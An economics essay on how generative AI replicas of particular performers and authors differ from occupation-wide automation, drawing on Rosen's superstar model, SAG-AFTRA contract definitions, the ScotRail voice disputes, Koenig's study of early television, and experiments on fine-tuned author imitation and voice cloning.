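# Replacing an occupation and replacing one worker: the economics of copying an individual's signature output

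## Replacing a kind of work and replacing one person's work

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Economists have mostly studied it one kind of work at a time, such as weaving, bookkeeping or connecting telephone calls. Customers in those trades rarely care which worker did the job. But readers buy a novel because a certain novelist wrote it, and studios pay a certain actor because audiences come to see that actor. Generative AI, software that learns patterns from existing text, sound or images and produces new material from them, can supply a voice for a job that almost any trained speaker could have done. It can also produce new work that passes for one particular person's.

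Automating railway announcements replaces a kind of work rather than one person's work. In 2025 ScotRail, Scotland's government-owned train operator, put a synthetic Scottish voice called Iona on some of its trains. According to the BBC's *'Stop using my voice'*, Iona reads aloud whatever a user types, and it replaced messages recorded by human announcers. One passenger told the BBC that it sounded robotic, a complaint about competence that any good announcer could have resolved.

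Backstage's guide for actors, *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations*, includes an example of replacing one person's work. Seth Rogen plays two generations of one family in the comedy *An American Pickle* (2020), and the entertainment lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto asks what would follow if a digital copy of him had played one of them. The copy would have replaced some of Rogen's own days on set. A copy of another comedian, however skilled, would have been useless because the film depends on the same man playing both parts.

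Replacing a kind of work differs from replacing one person's work in whether the buyer would accept any competent worker's output or only that person's. In *occupational substitution*, any competent worker would do, and a machine takes over the job without needing to resemble anyone. In *individual substitution*, the buyer wants a particular person's work, and a machine produces new work that passes for it or serves in its place. *Signature output* is work that buyers want because a particular person made it, or because it sounds, looks or reads like that person's.

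The test applies to a sale, so it does not sort people or software into fixed groups. An actor may voice the lead in a cartoon for a studio that wants her name on the poster, then record a telephone menu for a bank that doesn't care who she is. The answer can also fall between yes and no. A producer may prefer one singer but hire a sound-alike if that singer is unavailable or too expensive. A worker hired for this reason is a *near rival*.

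### The task account of automation

The standard economic account has no place for this preference, and its algebra shows why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treat a job as a series of tasks and ask which of them a computer can perform. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as in monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Their example of a nonroutine task was driving through city traffic, because nobody could write down the rules for it. Computers replace workers in routine tasks and make workers in nonroutine tasks more productive. In US data for 1960 to 1998, they found that industries that computerised quickly had shifted away from routine work, and that the model could explain about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

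Their production function is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1,

where Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital and L_N is nonroutine labour. Because L_R and C simply add together, a unit of computer capital does exactly what a unit of routine labour does. No employer will then pay more for the labour than the computer costs, and as computers get cheaper the wage for a unit of routine work falls with them.

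The units matter as much as the addition. Autor and colleagues measure labour in "efficiency units", which count how much of a task a worker gets done. Each worker can supply a certain number of routine units or a certain number of nonroutine ones, and chooses whichever mix pays better. Someone who supplies 0.8 of a unit is worth exactly two people who supply 0.4 each. Ability enters as quantity, and two workers with the same numbers are, for the model's purposes, the same worker. For train announcements this loses very little. For Rogen it loses the whole point, since the output of several other comedians does not add up to his. (Sherwin Rosen's 1981 model of superstar markets starts from the opposite assumption, that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater.)

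Later versions of the framework are more flexible about which tasks machines can do. In the review *Tasks At Work* (2025), each task goes either to workers of some skill type or to capital, and new technology can automate tasks, create new ones, or raise the productivity of the labour or capital already doing them. Machines also no longer need explicit rules, since a system like Iona learns from recordings. But the framework still groups workers by skill. A task called "sound like Seth Rogen", which a single worker can perform, would be an odd fit, because the 2003 wage result relies on many workers competing with one another. With a single supplier, the price depends on bargaining.

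A worker's *outside option* is what the worker would earn if no deal were made. *Rent* is pay above the least the worker would accept to do the job, so extra pay for danger or discomfort does not count. The *producer's fallback* is what the hiring side would gain without this worker. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents to the task model and shows that firms target high-rent tasks for automation, which makes workers' wage losses larger. In the model in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2019), the mere possibility of automating a vacancy improves the firm's fallback and lowers the bargained wage, even though firms never automate most vacancies.

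Unlike these rents, which belong to jobs, a star's rent belongs to one person and depends on the producer having no good alternative. A convincing copy would be a good alternative if the producer could use it without permission. If the star controls the copy, the star can sell it too.

Economists do have tools for workers who differ in kind. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) places two creators at opposite ends of a line that represents taste, with buyers spread evenly between them. A buyer's gain from a purchase is the quality of the work, minus its price, minus the distance to its creator. This turns the yes-or-no test into an amount of money, the discount a buyer would need to switch creators. If the two creators are equally good, a buyer who sits 0.1 from one and 0.9 from the other would need a discount of 0.8 to switch,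 while a buyer in the middle would need none. The nearer creator's work is therefore close to signature output for the first buyer but just content for the buyer in the middle.

### A performance, a performer and a trade

A machine can copy a finished performance, a person's capacity to give new ones, or the typical output of an occupation.

A recording copies a finished performance. The announcer recorded each of ScotRail's older messages once, and the trains played it thousands of times. That saved the railway from paying someone to repeat the words, but a new station or safety notice still required another studio session.

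A replica copies a performer's capacity to perform, so it can produce a performance the performer never gave from a script the performer has never seen. The 2025 contract for video-game performers defines a "vocal digital replica" as an AI voice, created primarily from a performer's work under union contracts, that generates new dialogue, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Unlike a recording, which competes with the performer's repeat performances, a replica competes with new work the performer hopes to sell.

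A generic model copies what is typical of a trade, such as a clear Scottish announcer's voice or competent background piano. Like a replica, it produces new work on demand, but that work only has to meet the standard of the occupation. It therefore threatens the future work of everyone who does that job for buyers who do not mind who does it. The software behind a replica and a generic model can be much the same, but only the replica's output has to resemble a particular person's work.

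### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

Film and television contracts draw a similar line, based on whether a performer is recognizable. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the agreement between the main US screen actors' union and the studios, defines two kinds of digital replica for principal performers. One, the "employment-based" replica, is a digital copy of a performer's voice or likeness, made in connection with a job under the contract and with the performer's physical participation. Unlike a recording, it is made to portray the performer in scenes or sound "in which the performer did not actually perform".

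An "independently created" replica requires no such job. It gives the clear impression of a real performer with a recognisable voice or likeness, and it plays a character in a film although nobody has hired that performer for the role. The 2026 contract widened the employment-based kind to include replicas that producers build from footage they shot for the film itself. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that these "no scan" replicas carry the same protections.

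A "synthetic performer", which the 2026 contract shortens to a "Synthetic", also gives the clear impression of a real performer, but one who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". No human supplies the voice, and no human has been hired for the role. *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), a SAG-AFTRA bulletin to members, defines the term more strictly, requiring a synthetic performer to be wholly synthetic and "not based on an actual performer". Read literally, that would rule out a figure generated by a system trained on real actors' films. The contract can hardly exclude such figures, because it commits the studios to discuss payment for performances used to train systems that make synthetic performers. The distinction depends on whether an audience can recognise a real performer, but the definitions don't specify how many people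 must do so or how surely.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, made a similar point in May 2026 in an interview for TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The new contract requires a producer who wants to use a synthetic in a human role to show that it adds significant value, including compared with a digital replica. Crabtree-Ireland said that a replica draws on a union performer who is owed pay and has a right of consent, and called this "the primary difference between a replica and a synthetic". He saw "very little distinction between the two" in their capabilities.

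He had a reason to say so, since the closer the two are in capability, the harder it is for a producer to justify using a synthetic. The remark is still plausible as a description of what either can put on a screen, but it describes what audiences want less well. A replica of an obscure actor and a synthetic are near-perfect substitutes in the role of a shopkeeper with two lines, but a replica of Rogen and a synthetic are different goods in a part written around him, because only the replica attracts his fans.

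### Cases in between

Some copies are hard to classify this way, such as a voice with no name attached. David Greene used to host *Morning Edition* on NPR, the US public radio network. In autumn 2024, a former colleague wrote to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The colleague meant NotebookLM, a Google tool that produces podcast-like summaries with a male and a female voice. Greene heard his own verbal tics in the male voice, according to TheWrap, and sued in January 2026. Google called the suit baseless and said that a paid professional actor had recorded the voice, Android Authority (2026) reported.

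Greene's friends can judge fairly well whether the voice resembles his, but they cannot tell where the resemblance came from, because an actor may simply sound like him. Whether the tool replaces a kind of work or Greene himself is a separate, economic question. Someone who wants a document read aloud in a pleasant radio manner would probably accept many other hosts, so for that listener the tool replaces a kind of work. If a podcast company wanted Greene but settled for this voice because it was close enough, the tool would be replacing Greene. The same voice could do both, and we could not work out how many buyers there are of each kind from knowing whether Google copied him.

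The distinction is harder to draw when a replica blends several people. The *donors* to a replica or a generic model are the people whose recordings or works go into it. Under the 2023 screen contract, a producer who prompts a system with performers' names and features needs consent from each performer whose feature is recognisable in the result. The contract gives the example of a face with "Performer 1's eyes, Performer 2's mouth". The clause lists eyes, nose, mouth and ears but does not mention voices, and a blended voice has no parts as easy to identify. If listeners can still recognise one donor, some buyers may use the blend in place of that donor. Each added donor probably makes this less likely and brings the voice closer to the ordinary sound of the trade, but there is no obvious number of donors at which the blend stops being a copy of anyone.

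Iona is a borderline case because its voice came from a recognisable person. Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, the Swedish firm that sells Iona. She says she understood that they were for accessibility and e-learning software. ReadSpeaker insists that a "very clear contract" allowed the use, according to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*. Potter described her position to the BBC as "competing with a robotic version of yourself".

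ScotRail seems to have wanted a Scottish announcer, not Potter in particular. Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, reported that in December 2025 it introduced an AI voice based on one of its employees, Vannessa Sloan. Eight members of staff had recorded samples, according to Russell, in *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row*, and Sloan then spent 18 sessions in the studio. An operator that can choose a voice from among eight employees is buying a kind of work. But ScotRail also called Sloan a familiar presence for passengers, so perhaps a little of the value was hers alone.

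Some of Potter's other clients may have booked her for the way she sounds, and for them an AI trained on her voice is a much closer substitute than one trained on a thousand Scots. The same holds in Luo and colleagues' model. When the AI learns from only one creator, the effort a buyer must spend to get a satisfactory result rises one for one with the buyer's distance from that creator, so the tool is easiest to use for people who already liked her work. An AI trained on only a few creators also depends more on each of them. With two creators of equal weight, losing either lowers the AI's quality by half of that creator's own quality score, whereas losing one from a pool of thousands would have little effect.

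That dependence gives a donor something to sell even after buyers stop paying for her work. In the same model, when the platform has to pay for training data, the lower-quality creator loses all her sales but still supplies data. Potter is in a weaker position because ReadSpeaker already has her recordings. When ScotRail changed voices, Iona was still on sale to other businesses.

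## Why some workers earn far more than close rivals, and what a copy does to that

A leading film actor can earn many times as much as one whom audiences like almost as well. *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, still provides the standard model of how this can happen. In a *superstar market*, small differences in talent or fame bring large differences in audience and income.

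Rosen's explanation depends on two conditions. The first is imperfect substitution between sellers, in which buyers won't accept several weaker performances in place of one strong one. In the handbook chapter *Superstars*, Schulze repeats Rosen's example of a surgeon who saves 10 percent more lives than other surgeons. Most people would pay that surgeon a premium of more than 10 percent. The second is joint consumption, in which one piece of work serves many buyers. For example, a novelist writes a book once, whether a hundred people read it or a million.

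### From small differences in quality to large differences in income

Rosen expressed the preference for quality as a cost. A concert costs the listener a ticket price p, plus a fixed cost s for the evening and the journey, which is the same whoever is singing. If the concert has quality z, the full price of one unit of quality is

v = (p + s)/z.

Listeners who are all alike will go to whichever singer offers the lowest v. A singer who asks for more than that sells nothing, so every singer with an audience ends up at the same v. Rearranging gives the price line

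p = vz − s.

In an invented example, three singers have qualities 10, 8 and 5, the fixed cost s is 2, and v is 1, so they charge 8, 6 and 3. The best singer is twice as good as the weakest but charges 2.7 times as much, because two concerts by the weakest singer take up two evenings. The listener would pay 6 for the tickets and 4 in fixed costs, the same total of 10 as for one concert by the best singer. If s were zero, price would be proportional to quality, and two weak singers would add up to one good one, as workers do in the task model.

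A gap between 8 and 6 is hardly enough to make anyone a superstar. The larger gap comes from the size of the audience. In a concert hall, each extra listener makes the evening slightly worse for the others, since the back rows hear and see less. Rosen wrote the quality of the evening as z = h(q, m), where q is the singer's talent, m is the number of buyers, and z falls as m rises. He treated the loss as an external diseconomy of scale, which Schulze calls congestion.

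Suppose the quality of the concert falls by one point for every 100 listeners. The singer with talent 10 earns most by selling 400 tickets at 4 each, for an income of 1,600. The singer with talent 8 sells 300 tickets at 3 and earns 900, and the singer with talent 5 sells 150 at 1.5 and earns 225. The best singer is 25 percent more talented than the second but earns 78 percent more, because she sells more tickets and charges more for each.

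Broadcasting weakens the crowding. If crowding becomes ten times weaker and the extra supply pushes v down from 1 to 0.5, the three singers' incomes become 4,500, 2,000 and 125. The top singer's income has almost tripled and the weakest singer's has fallen by nearly half, although nobody's talent has changed. If crowding disappeared, as it nearly does for records and films, the best performer would serve the whole market. Even then, as Schulze points out, she could charge only a little more than the price at which her closest competitor would enter the market.

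Rosen wrote that television "clones" a performance. A replica instead clones the performer, which eases the limit on the star's time. Jobs that a busy star turns down go to near rivals, but her replica could take them. Replicas therefore bring superstar economics to made-to-order work, where stars' limited time has so far left jobs for other people.

### What a copy does to prices

The next example adds a machine to the market with the same three sellers. It ignores crowding to keep the arithmetic simple. Buyers are still identical, and s remains 2.

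| Situation | Seller of quality 10 | Seller of quality 8 | Seller of quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine, v = 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Free generic machine of quality 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Free perfect copy of the best seller | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best seller owns the copy, rivals need at least 2 | just under 3 | no sales | no sales |

A free generic machine of quality 5 costs the buyer only the fixed cost, s = 2, so its full price per unit of quality is 2/5, or 0.4. Human sellers have to match that, so a seller of quality z can charge at most s(z/5 − 1). The best seller loses the most money, 6 per sale, but the smallest share of her price, 75 percent. The quality-8 seller loses 80 percent and the quality-5 seller loses everything. The top two sellers both earn much less, but the best seller's price rises from a third above the quality-8 seller's to two thirds above it.

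A machine that can do only the weakest seller's job still cuts the star's pay. In the lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) draws a similar lesson from a related model in which the best workers go to the largest firms. Each worker's pay in that model depends on the quality of those ranked below, because the employer would otherwise hire the next person down.

A free perfect copy of the best seller lowers the full price to 2/10, or 0.2. Neither she nor the other two sellers, whom nobody has copied, can then charge anything for doing what the copy does. At a full price of 0.2, the quality-8 seller would have to pay buyers 0.4 each to come. Even an imperfect free copy, of quality 9, would leave the best seller only about 0.2 per sale and her rivals nothing.

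Owning the copy changes the result for the star but does little for her rivals. If each rival needs at least 2 per sale to stay in the business, the quality-8 rival can offer a full price of (2 + 2)/8, or 0.5. The star matches that at a price of 3, so she can take the whole market by charging just under 3. She charged 8 before, so she earns more only if the copy multiplies her sales by more than about 2.7, ignoring the cost of running it. If the free generic machine is also available, the most she can charge falls from 3 to 2, and she needs four times her old sales to earn as much as before.

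In the last row, the near rival loses her sales even though the machine imitates the star. The rival's outside option still sets the star's price. If she could earn more elsewhere and needed 4 per sale, the star could charge just under 5.5.

These results depend on ranking every seller on a single scale of quality. On that scale, a replica of the star does exactly as much damage as any other synthetic performer of quality 10. Schulze notes that Rosen deliberately left out differences in kind between sellers, and that his model would predict only two or three film superstars of each sex. Real buyers differ in taste and like variety. When a buyer wants one particular performer's voice, as in Luo and colleagues' model of buyers spread along a line, a generic machine limits the price that performer can charge less tightly than the table suggests, but a good replica of the performer still limits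 it tightly.

### What television did to entertainers

Rosen's model predicts that a technology which widens audiences will concentrate income at the top. Economists used the model for decades without directly testing this main prediction. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, tested it on the arrival of television in the United States. Before television, successful entertainers typically played to live audiences of a few hundred. Koenig estimates that theatres then held between 400 and 12,000 people, and that the largest show in a local area had an average potential audience of 62,000 in 1949.

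Most early television stations filmed live and close to their own transmitters because pictures relayed over long distances were poor. When a city got a station, its best local entertainers gained a larger audience. One was Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and played exotic music in a jewelled turban on the Los Angeles station KTLA.

Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. He compared changes in their pay in places that gained a television station with changes over the same years in places that did not. The comparison would be misleading if stations had gone to cities where entertainers were about to prosper anyway. This is less likely because the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, set its priorities by fixed characteristics such as population.

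An unplanned halt in licensing allowed a better check. In 1948 the Commission discovered that an error in its model of how signals travel had led to interference between neighbouring stations, so it stopped all licensing for four years. Cities that had been next in line got no stations during that time. If a hidden local boom explained the results, entertainers in those cities should have become richer too, but Koenig found no change in their earnings. He also found no change for doctors, engineers and managers in the cities that did get stations.

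A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who were in the top 1 percent of all US earners, from about 4 percent to 8 percent. The number earning between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though the estimate is also consistent with no effect. Fewer entertainers' jobs paid between the 25th and 90th percentiles, and the share of low-paid entertainers grew. The winners were mostly people who were already doing well. Koenig traced a list of 1950 television stars back to the 1940 census and found that about 60 percent of them had been in the top tenth of earners.

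Entertainers' employment also fell, by about 13 percent, in areas that could receive a television signal. The fall is more certain than its size, since the margin of error runs from about 1 percent to over 20 percent. Many of the places that lost jobs had no station of their own from which local stars could benefit. Stations were filming in only about 5 percent of local labour markets in 1949, but by 1969 television signals reached all of them.

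After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, filming moved to national centres, and by 1970 entertainers in cities with early stations had lost their advantage. Early television had made Pandit a local star, but videotape put him in competition with performers across the country. He tried for national fame and failed, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano again and playing at events including mall openings.

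The task model would not easily produce this pattern. As Koenig points out, one would have to assume that the technology helped the most productive workers most, which amounts to assuming the result. In Rosen's model, everyone has access to the same technology, and the concentration results from buyers' choices. This should happen only in some trades, however. In the American Economic Association's summary *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), Koenig says superstar effects do not arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one.

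### Why a replica may not work like television

Koenig's study is good evidence about joint consumption, but a replica depends less on the star than early television did. She had to be in the studio for every show, so she could ask for a share of what the larger audience was worth. A replica requires her only until somebody has enough recordings. After that, her position depends on law and contract. It resembles the last row of the table if she controls the replica, and the row above, in which she earns nothing, if others can use it freely.

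Even with control, a star needs buyers who compete for her. In an appendix, Koenig found that top pay hardly grew in cities with one station but rose sharply in cities where several competed. The estimates are imprecise, but the explanation is simple. A lone station could keep most of the gain because the star had no other local station to work for. A voice actor whose replica can earn money only through one company's platform may be in a similar position.

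Television also brought in far more viewers than a theatre could hold. A replica brings in more customers only if there are jobs the star wanted but couldn't take, or buyers who couldn't afford her. A famous actor who turns down most offers may have plenty of both. A narrator with free days has fewer unmet requests, and her replica may mostly take over sessions she would have recorded herself. In the worked example, she would then have cut her price from 8 to 3 without selling close to 2.7 times as much.

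Another difference is that replicas arrived together with generic models, whereas television did not bring a cheap supply of passable new entertainers. The second row of the table shows how generic models can lower even a star's price.

The comparison is even less reassuring for workers in the middle. Mid-paid entertainers lost out to television even though it copied only performances, and the near rival in the table loses in every row with a machine. I expect the mid-level losses Koenig found to carry over to replicas more reliably than the gains at the top, which depend on who controls the copy and how many buyers compete for it.

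### Fame as the source of stardom

Rosen assumed that buyers can tell who is better. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2006) restates a rival theory he first published in 1985, in which many artists have enough talent to be stars but only a few become famous. He starts from a weakness that the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot identified in Rosen's account.

In Adler's version of the example, a show by artist A is worth $1 to each of two buyers, and a show by artist B is worth $2. Each artist can play to only one buyer, so A charges $1 and B charges $2. Now suppose copying becomes free. If B offers copies to both buyers at $1.50, A can win them both by charging 25 cents, since they would gain 75 cents from A's show and only 50 cents from B's. B has to come down to $1 and earns $2 in total, as before. This result depends on the small number of buyers. With ten, B could sell ten copies at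 $1. Still, the example shows that copying alone need not make the better artist rich, because cheap copies of her rival's show hold her price down.

Adler argues that shared knowledge keeps audiences loyal to the star. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about her, and they learn by listening, reading and talking to friends. Friends and articles that discuss a popular artist are easier to find, so each listener has a reason to choose the artist others have chosen. A small early lead, perhaps from luck or paid publicity, can grow into stardom. After that, an equally talented artist cannot win the audience even by charging less. Adler notes that nobody chooses a plumber this way, so equally good plumbers get the same amount of work.

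The evidence does not settle which theory is right, mainly because talent is hard to measure. William Hamlen compared the record sales of 115 singers with the harmonic quality of their voices. Better voices sold more, but sales differed much less than quality did, whereas Rosen's magnification implies that they should differ more. Schulze objects that voice quality is a poor measure of what pop fans pay for, citing Bob Dylan. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox showed that the spread of gold records among performers matches a snowball process in which each buyer tends to copy earlier buyers, but Schulze notes that a taste for quality combined with some love of variety could produce the same spread.

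Gergaud and Verardi (2021), in *Untalented but successful?*, avoided the problem by studying Pokémon trading cards, which have each character's abilities printed on them. Prices rose more and more steeply with ability, as Rosen would predict, but some weaker characters also became superstars for a short time. Both mechanisms probably operate among human performers too. Koenig's finding that most television stars were already well paid fits either theory, since high earners in 1940 may have been more talented, better known, or both.

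The predicted effect of a copy depends heavily on the choice of theory. If shared knowledge of the star adds 5 points to her quality of 10 in the worked example, her fame protects her from anything that copies only her sound. A free machine that sounds exactly like her, but that nobody connects with her, still offers only 10, so she can charge 1 per sale against it. In Rosen's version she could charge nothing. Against the free generic machine of quality 5, she can charge 4, twice as much as before.

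Fans' shared knowledge of a singer protects her much less from a copy that carries her name, if they treat its output as part of her work. They can discuss a new song by the copy as easily as one she recorded, so the copy draws on that same knowledge. That makes the right to use her name worth more than the technical ability to imitate her voice. But if the copy produced a different song for every listener, fans would have less in common to talk about, and some of the value that Adler describes might disappear.

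Adler's theory implies that unknown artists are vulnerable, because they have no fame to protect them and a generic model can match their sound. It also implies that a computer-generated singer could become a star, since luck and publicity could start the same self-reinforcing growth in popularity as they do for a human singer.

### Why known performers crowd out newcomers

An artist needs a first audience before popularity can build on itself. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, an article that shares its title with Autor's slides, explains why markets may give too few people that chance. In his model, talent is revealed only on the job, where every employer can see it. A studio that pays to try out a newcomer can't keep the benefit, because rivals will bid for anyone who succeeds. Newcomers can't afford to pay for the trial themselves. As a result, studios bid too much for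 people they already know, including many who are mediocre.

Autor illustrates this with invented figures for film stars. A film costs $4 million to make, and its quality equals its star's talent, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Nobody knows a newcomer's talent until the first film comes out. Newcomers work for nothing, and a career lasts up to 16 films. Since a newcomer's film has an expected quality of 50, studios break even when each point of quality brings in $80,000. They keep anyone who scores 50 or more. A star with talent 100 brings in $8 million and takes home $4 million after the cost of the film.

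If newcomers can pay $1.5 million for their first role, studios can afford to try more of them and keep only those who score at least 80. The average quality of films rises from 72 to 80, and the top star's pay falls from $4 million a film to $1 million. Three quarters of her original pay came from the difficulty of trying out other people. Autor concludes that discovering talent is costly, but that talent itself is not fundamentally scarce.

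*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* provides some direct evidence that employers behave this way, using four decades of performance records from one superstar labour market. More than a fifth of the experienced workers whom firms hired had shown less ability than the average recent novice. On a broader definition of mediocrity, the figure was around 40 percent.

Replicas of known performers could leave newcomers worse off. In Autor's first case, about 12 percent of films have a newcomer in the lead. If replicas let each established star make 30 further films instead of 15, and nothing else changed, that share would fall to about 6 percent. If every studio could use a copy of the best star for free, competition would push the value of a point of quality down to $40,000. A newcomer's film would then bring in $2 million on average and cost $4 million, so studios would lose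 money even if the newcomer worked for free. Audiences tire of seeing the same face, so newcomers would still have some openings that are not counted in these figures.

The same technology could also make newcomers cheaper to try. If AI tools cut the cost of a film from $4 million to $400,000, the top star's pay in Autor's first case would fall by the same proportion, because a studio could test an unknown for a tenth of the money. But Autor notes that discovering talent also takes attention, and cheaper production doesn't reduce that, because someone still has to spend time watching the unknown actor.

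## How closely a machine can reproduce one person's output

The worked examples of superstar markets assumed a perfect or near-perfect copy. Real copies fall short, and how far depends on what is being copied, how much material the builder has and which method they use.

### How a personal copy is built and what it costs

A personal copy usually starts with a general model already trained on data from many people. A speech model trained on many English voices can copy one woman's voice without recordings of her saying every word, because it only has to learn how she differs from other speakers.

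Conditioning gives the model a sample of her work when someone uses it and leaves the model unchanged. With text, people call this prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on her work, which changes the model's internal settings and takes more material.

Conditioning a voice model on one person takes very little recorded speech. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' "instant" cloning service, using two short recordings of each person. The service costs as little as $5 a month. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave the same service about four minutes of speech per person.

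Fine-tuning a model to write like a particular author takes whole books. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025, revised March 2026), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books. Tony Tulathimutte's came to only two books, and Haruki Murakami's to 22. The researchers cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. Given a description of a new scene, the trained copy writes it in that author's style.

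Training a model on an author's work and then generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The professional writers in the study would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only computing, and someone still has to steer the model and edit the raw text into a book. Even so, the cost is low enough that it protects almost no authors, and it could be worth copying one who sells a few hundred books a year.

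### The author-imitation experiment

To compare such a model's writing with that of skilled people, Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed description of what the new excerpt should contain.

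Three general models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked from the same prompt. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human and one machine excerpt. For the 30 authors with fine-tuned models, each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human ones.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online then judged the pairs without knowing which excerpt came from a machine. No writer judged their own work. In one task, the judges picked the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt that better captured its style. They made 10,920 judgments in all.

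The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the machine's excerpt 74 percent of the time, the odds of choosing the machine's are 74/26, or about 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human's are 26/74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 8.1. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human's excerpt.

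When readers choose between two options, the odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. The trained readers' ratio of 8.16 for style after fine-tuning means they chose the machine about three times for every time they chose a human, not eight. The table gives both measures, with the percentages for prompting calculated from the odds ratios.

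| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: machine chosen | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained readers clearly preferred the human imitators to the prompted models. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon said that these readers disliked over-explained emotions and stock metaphors. Fine-tuning removed many of these habits. An AI-writing detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The three general models date from 2024, so a current model might do better from the same prompt.

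General readers liked the machine's writing even before fine-tuning. But they agreed only weakly with one another, so the 80 percent in the table is an average over people with quite different tastes.

The fine-tuned model won more than half of the style judgments for 29 of the 30 authors, and the median author's model won 83 percent. A model's win rate was not systematically related to the amount of text it had learned from, so having published only two books gives an author little protection. But Dhillon named Tulathimutte as an author whose style the model struggled to copy, and suggested the small number of books as one reason. He also mentioned Tulathimutte's transgressive humour and internet slang, which seem at least as likely to be the cause, given that the amount of text made no systematic difference across the 30 authors.

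The lack of a link between corpus size and score is weaker evidence than it looks. Each author's score depends on a single machine excerpt, so one unusually good or bad passage could change it a lot. For four authors with a lot of text, including Murakami and Atwood, the researchers made one training pass through the books instead of three, which may have hidden some of the benefit of more text. Every author in the study had written at least a book or two, so the result can't be extended to a writer with three published stories.

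### Better than the imitators, not better than the authors

None of the 50 authors competed in this experiment. Skilled writers trying to sound like Rushdie or Atwood wrote the human excerpts, so they were near rivals in the sense used earlier. The study shows machines beating these near rivals at imitation, but it does not show that readers would choose the machine over Rushdie. In the worked example with sellers of quality 10, 8 and 5, the result suggests that the copy now ranks above the seller of quality 8, but it does not show how close the copy comes to 10.

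The fine-tuned models also had an advantage in the contest because they had learned from an author's complete works, while the human writers received 20 passages. A novelist hired to continue a dead author's series would normally read all the books first.

The instructions also gave the writers and the models scenes that the original authors had invented, which they only had to put into words. The instructions for imitating Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, for instance, describe a scene from her fiction in which a character called Ifemelu, emboldened by white wine, tells a dinner party what it is like to date a white person in America. The experiment therefore did not test whether a machine can invent such scenes, which may be part of why readers buy Adichie's books.

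Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their findings bear on copyright law's test of harm to the market for the original work. To support that argument, they would also need to show that an AI that beats an author's imitators would take sales from the author. They also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. But according to the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), the newspaper had asked the AI to write "using its own voice", so the quiz compared general writing ability rather than imitation.

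These results most threaten writers whom publishers hire to sound like someone else, because the fine-tuned model competes with them directly and performed better at that skill.

### Cloned voices

A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like its target, so listening tests have to measure the two separately. Barrington and colleagues tested both. To test identity, they played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. The median listener said yes to 100 percent of pairs when both clips were real recordings of one person, 83 percent when one clip was a clone, and 11 percent when the clips were of two different people with similar voices.

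Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether the voice was real. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 simulated scam calls, listeners did worse than guessing.

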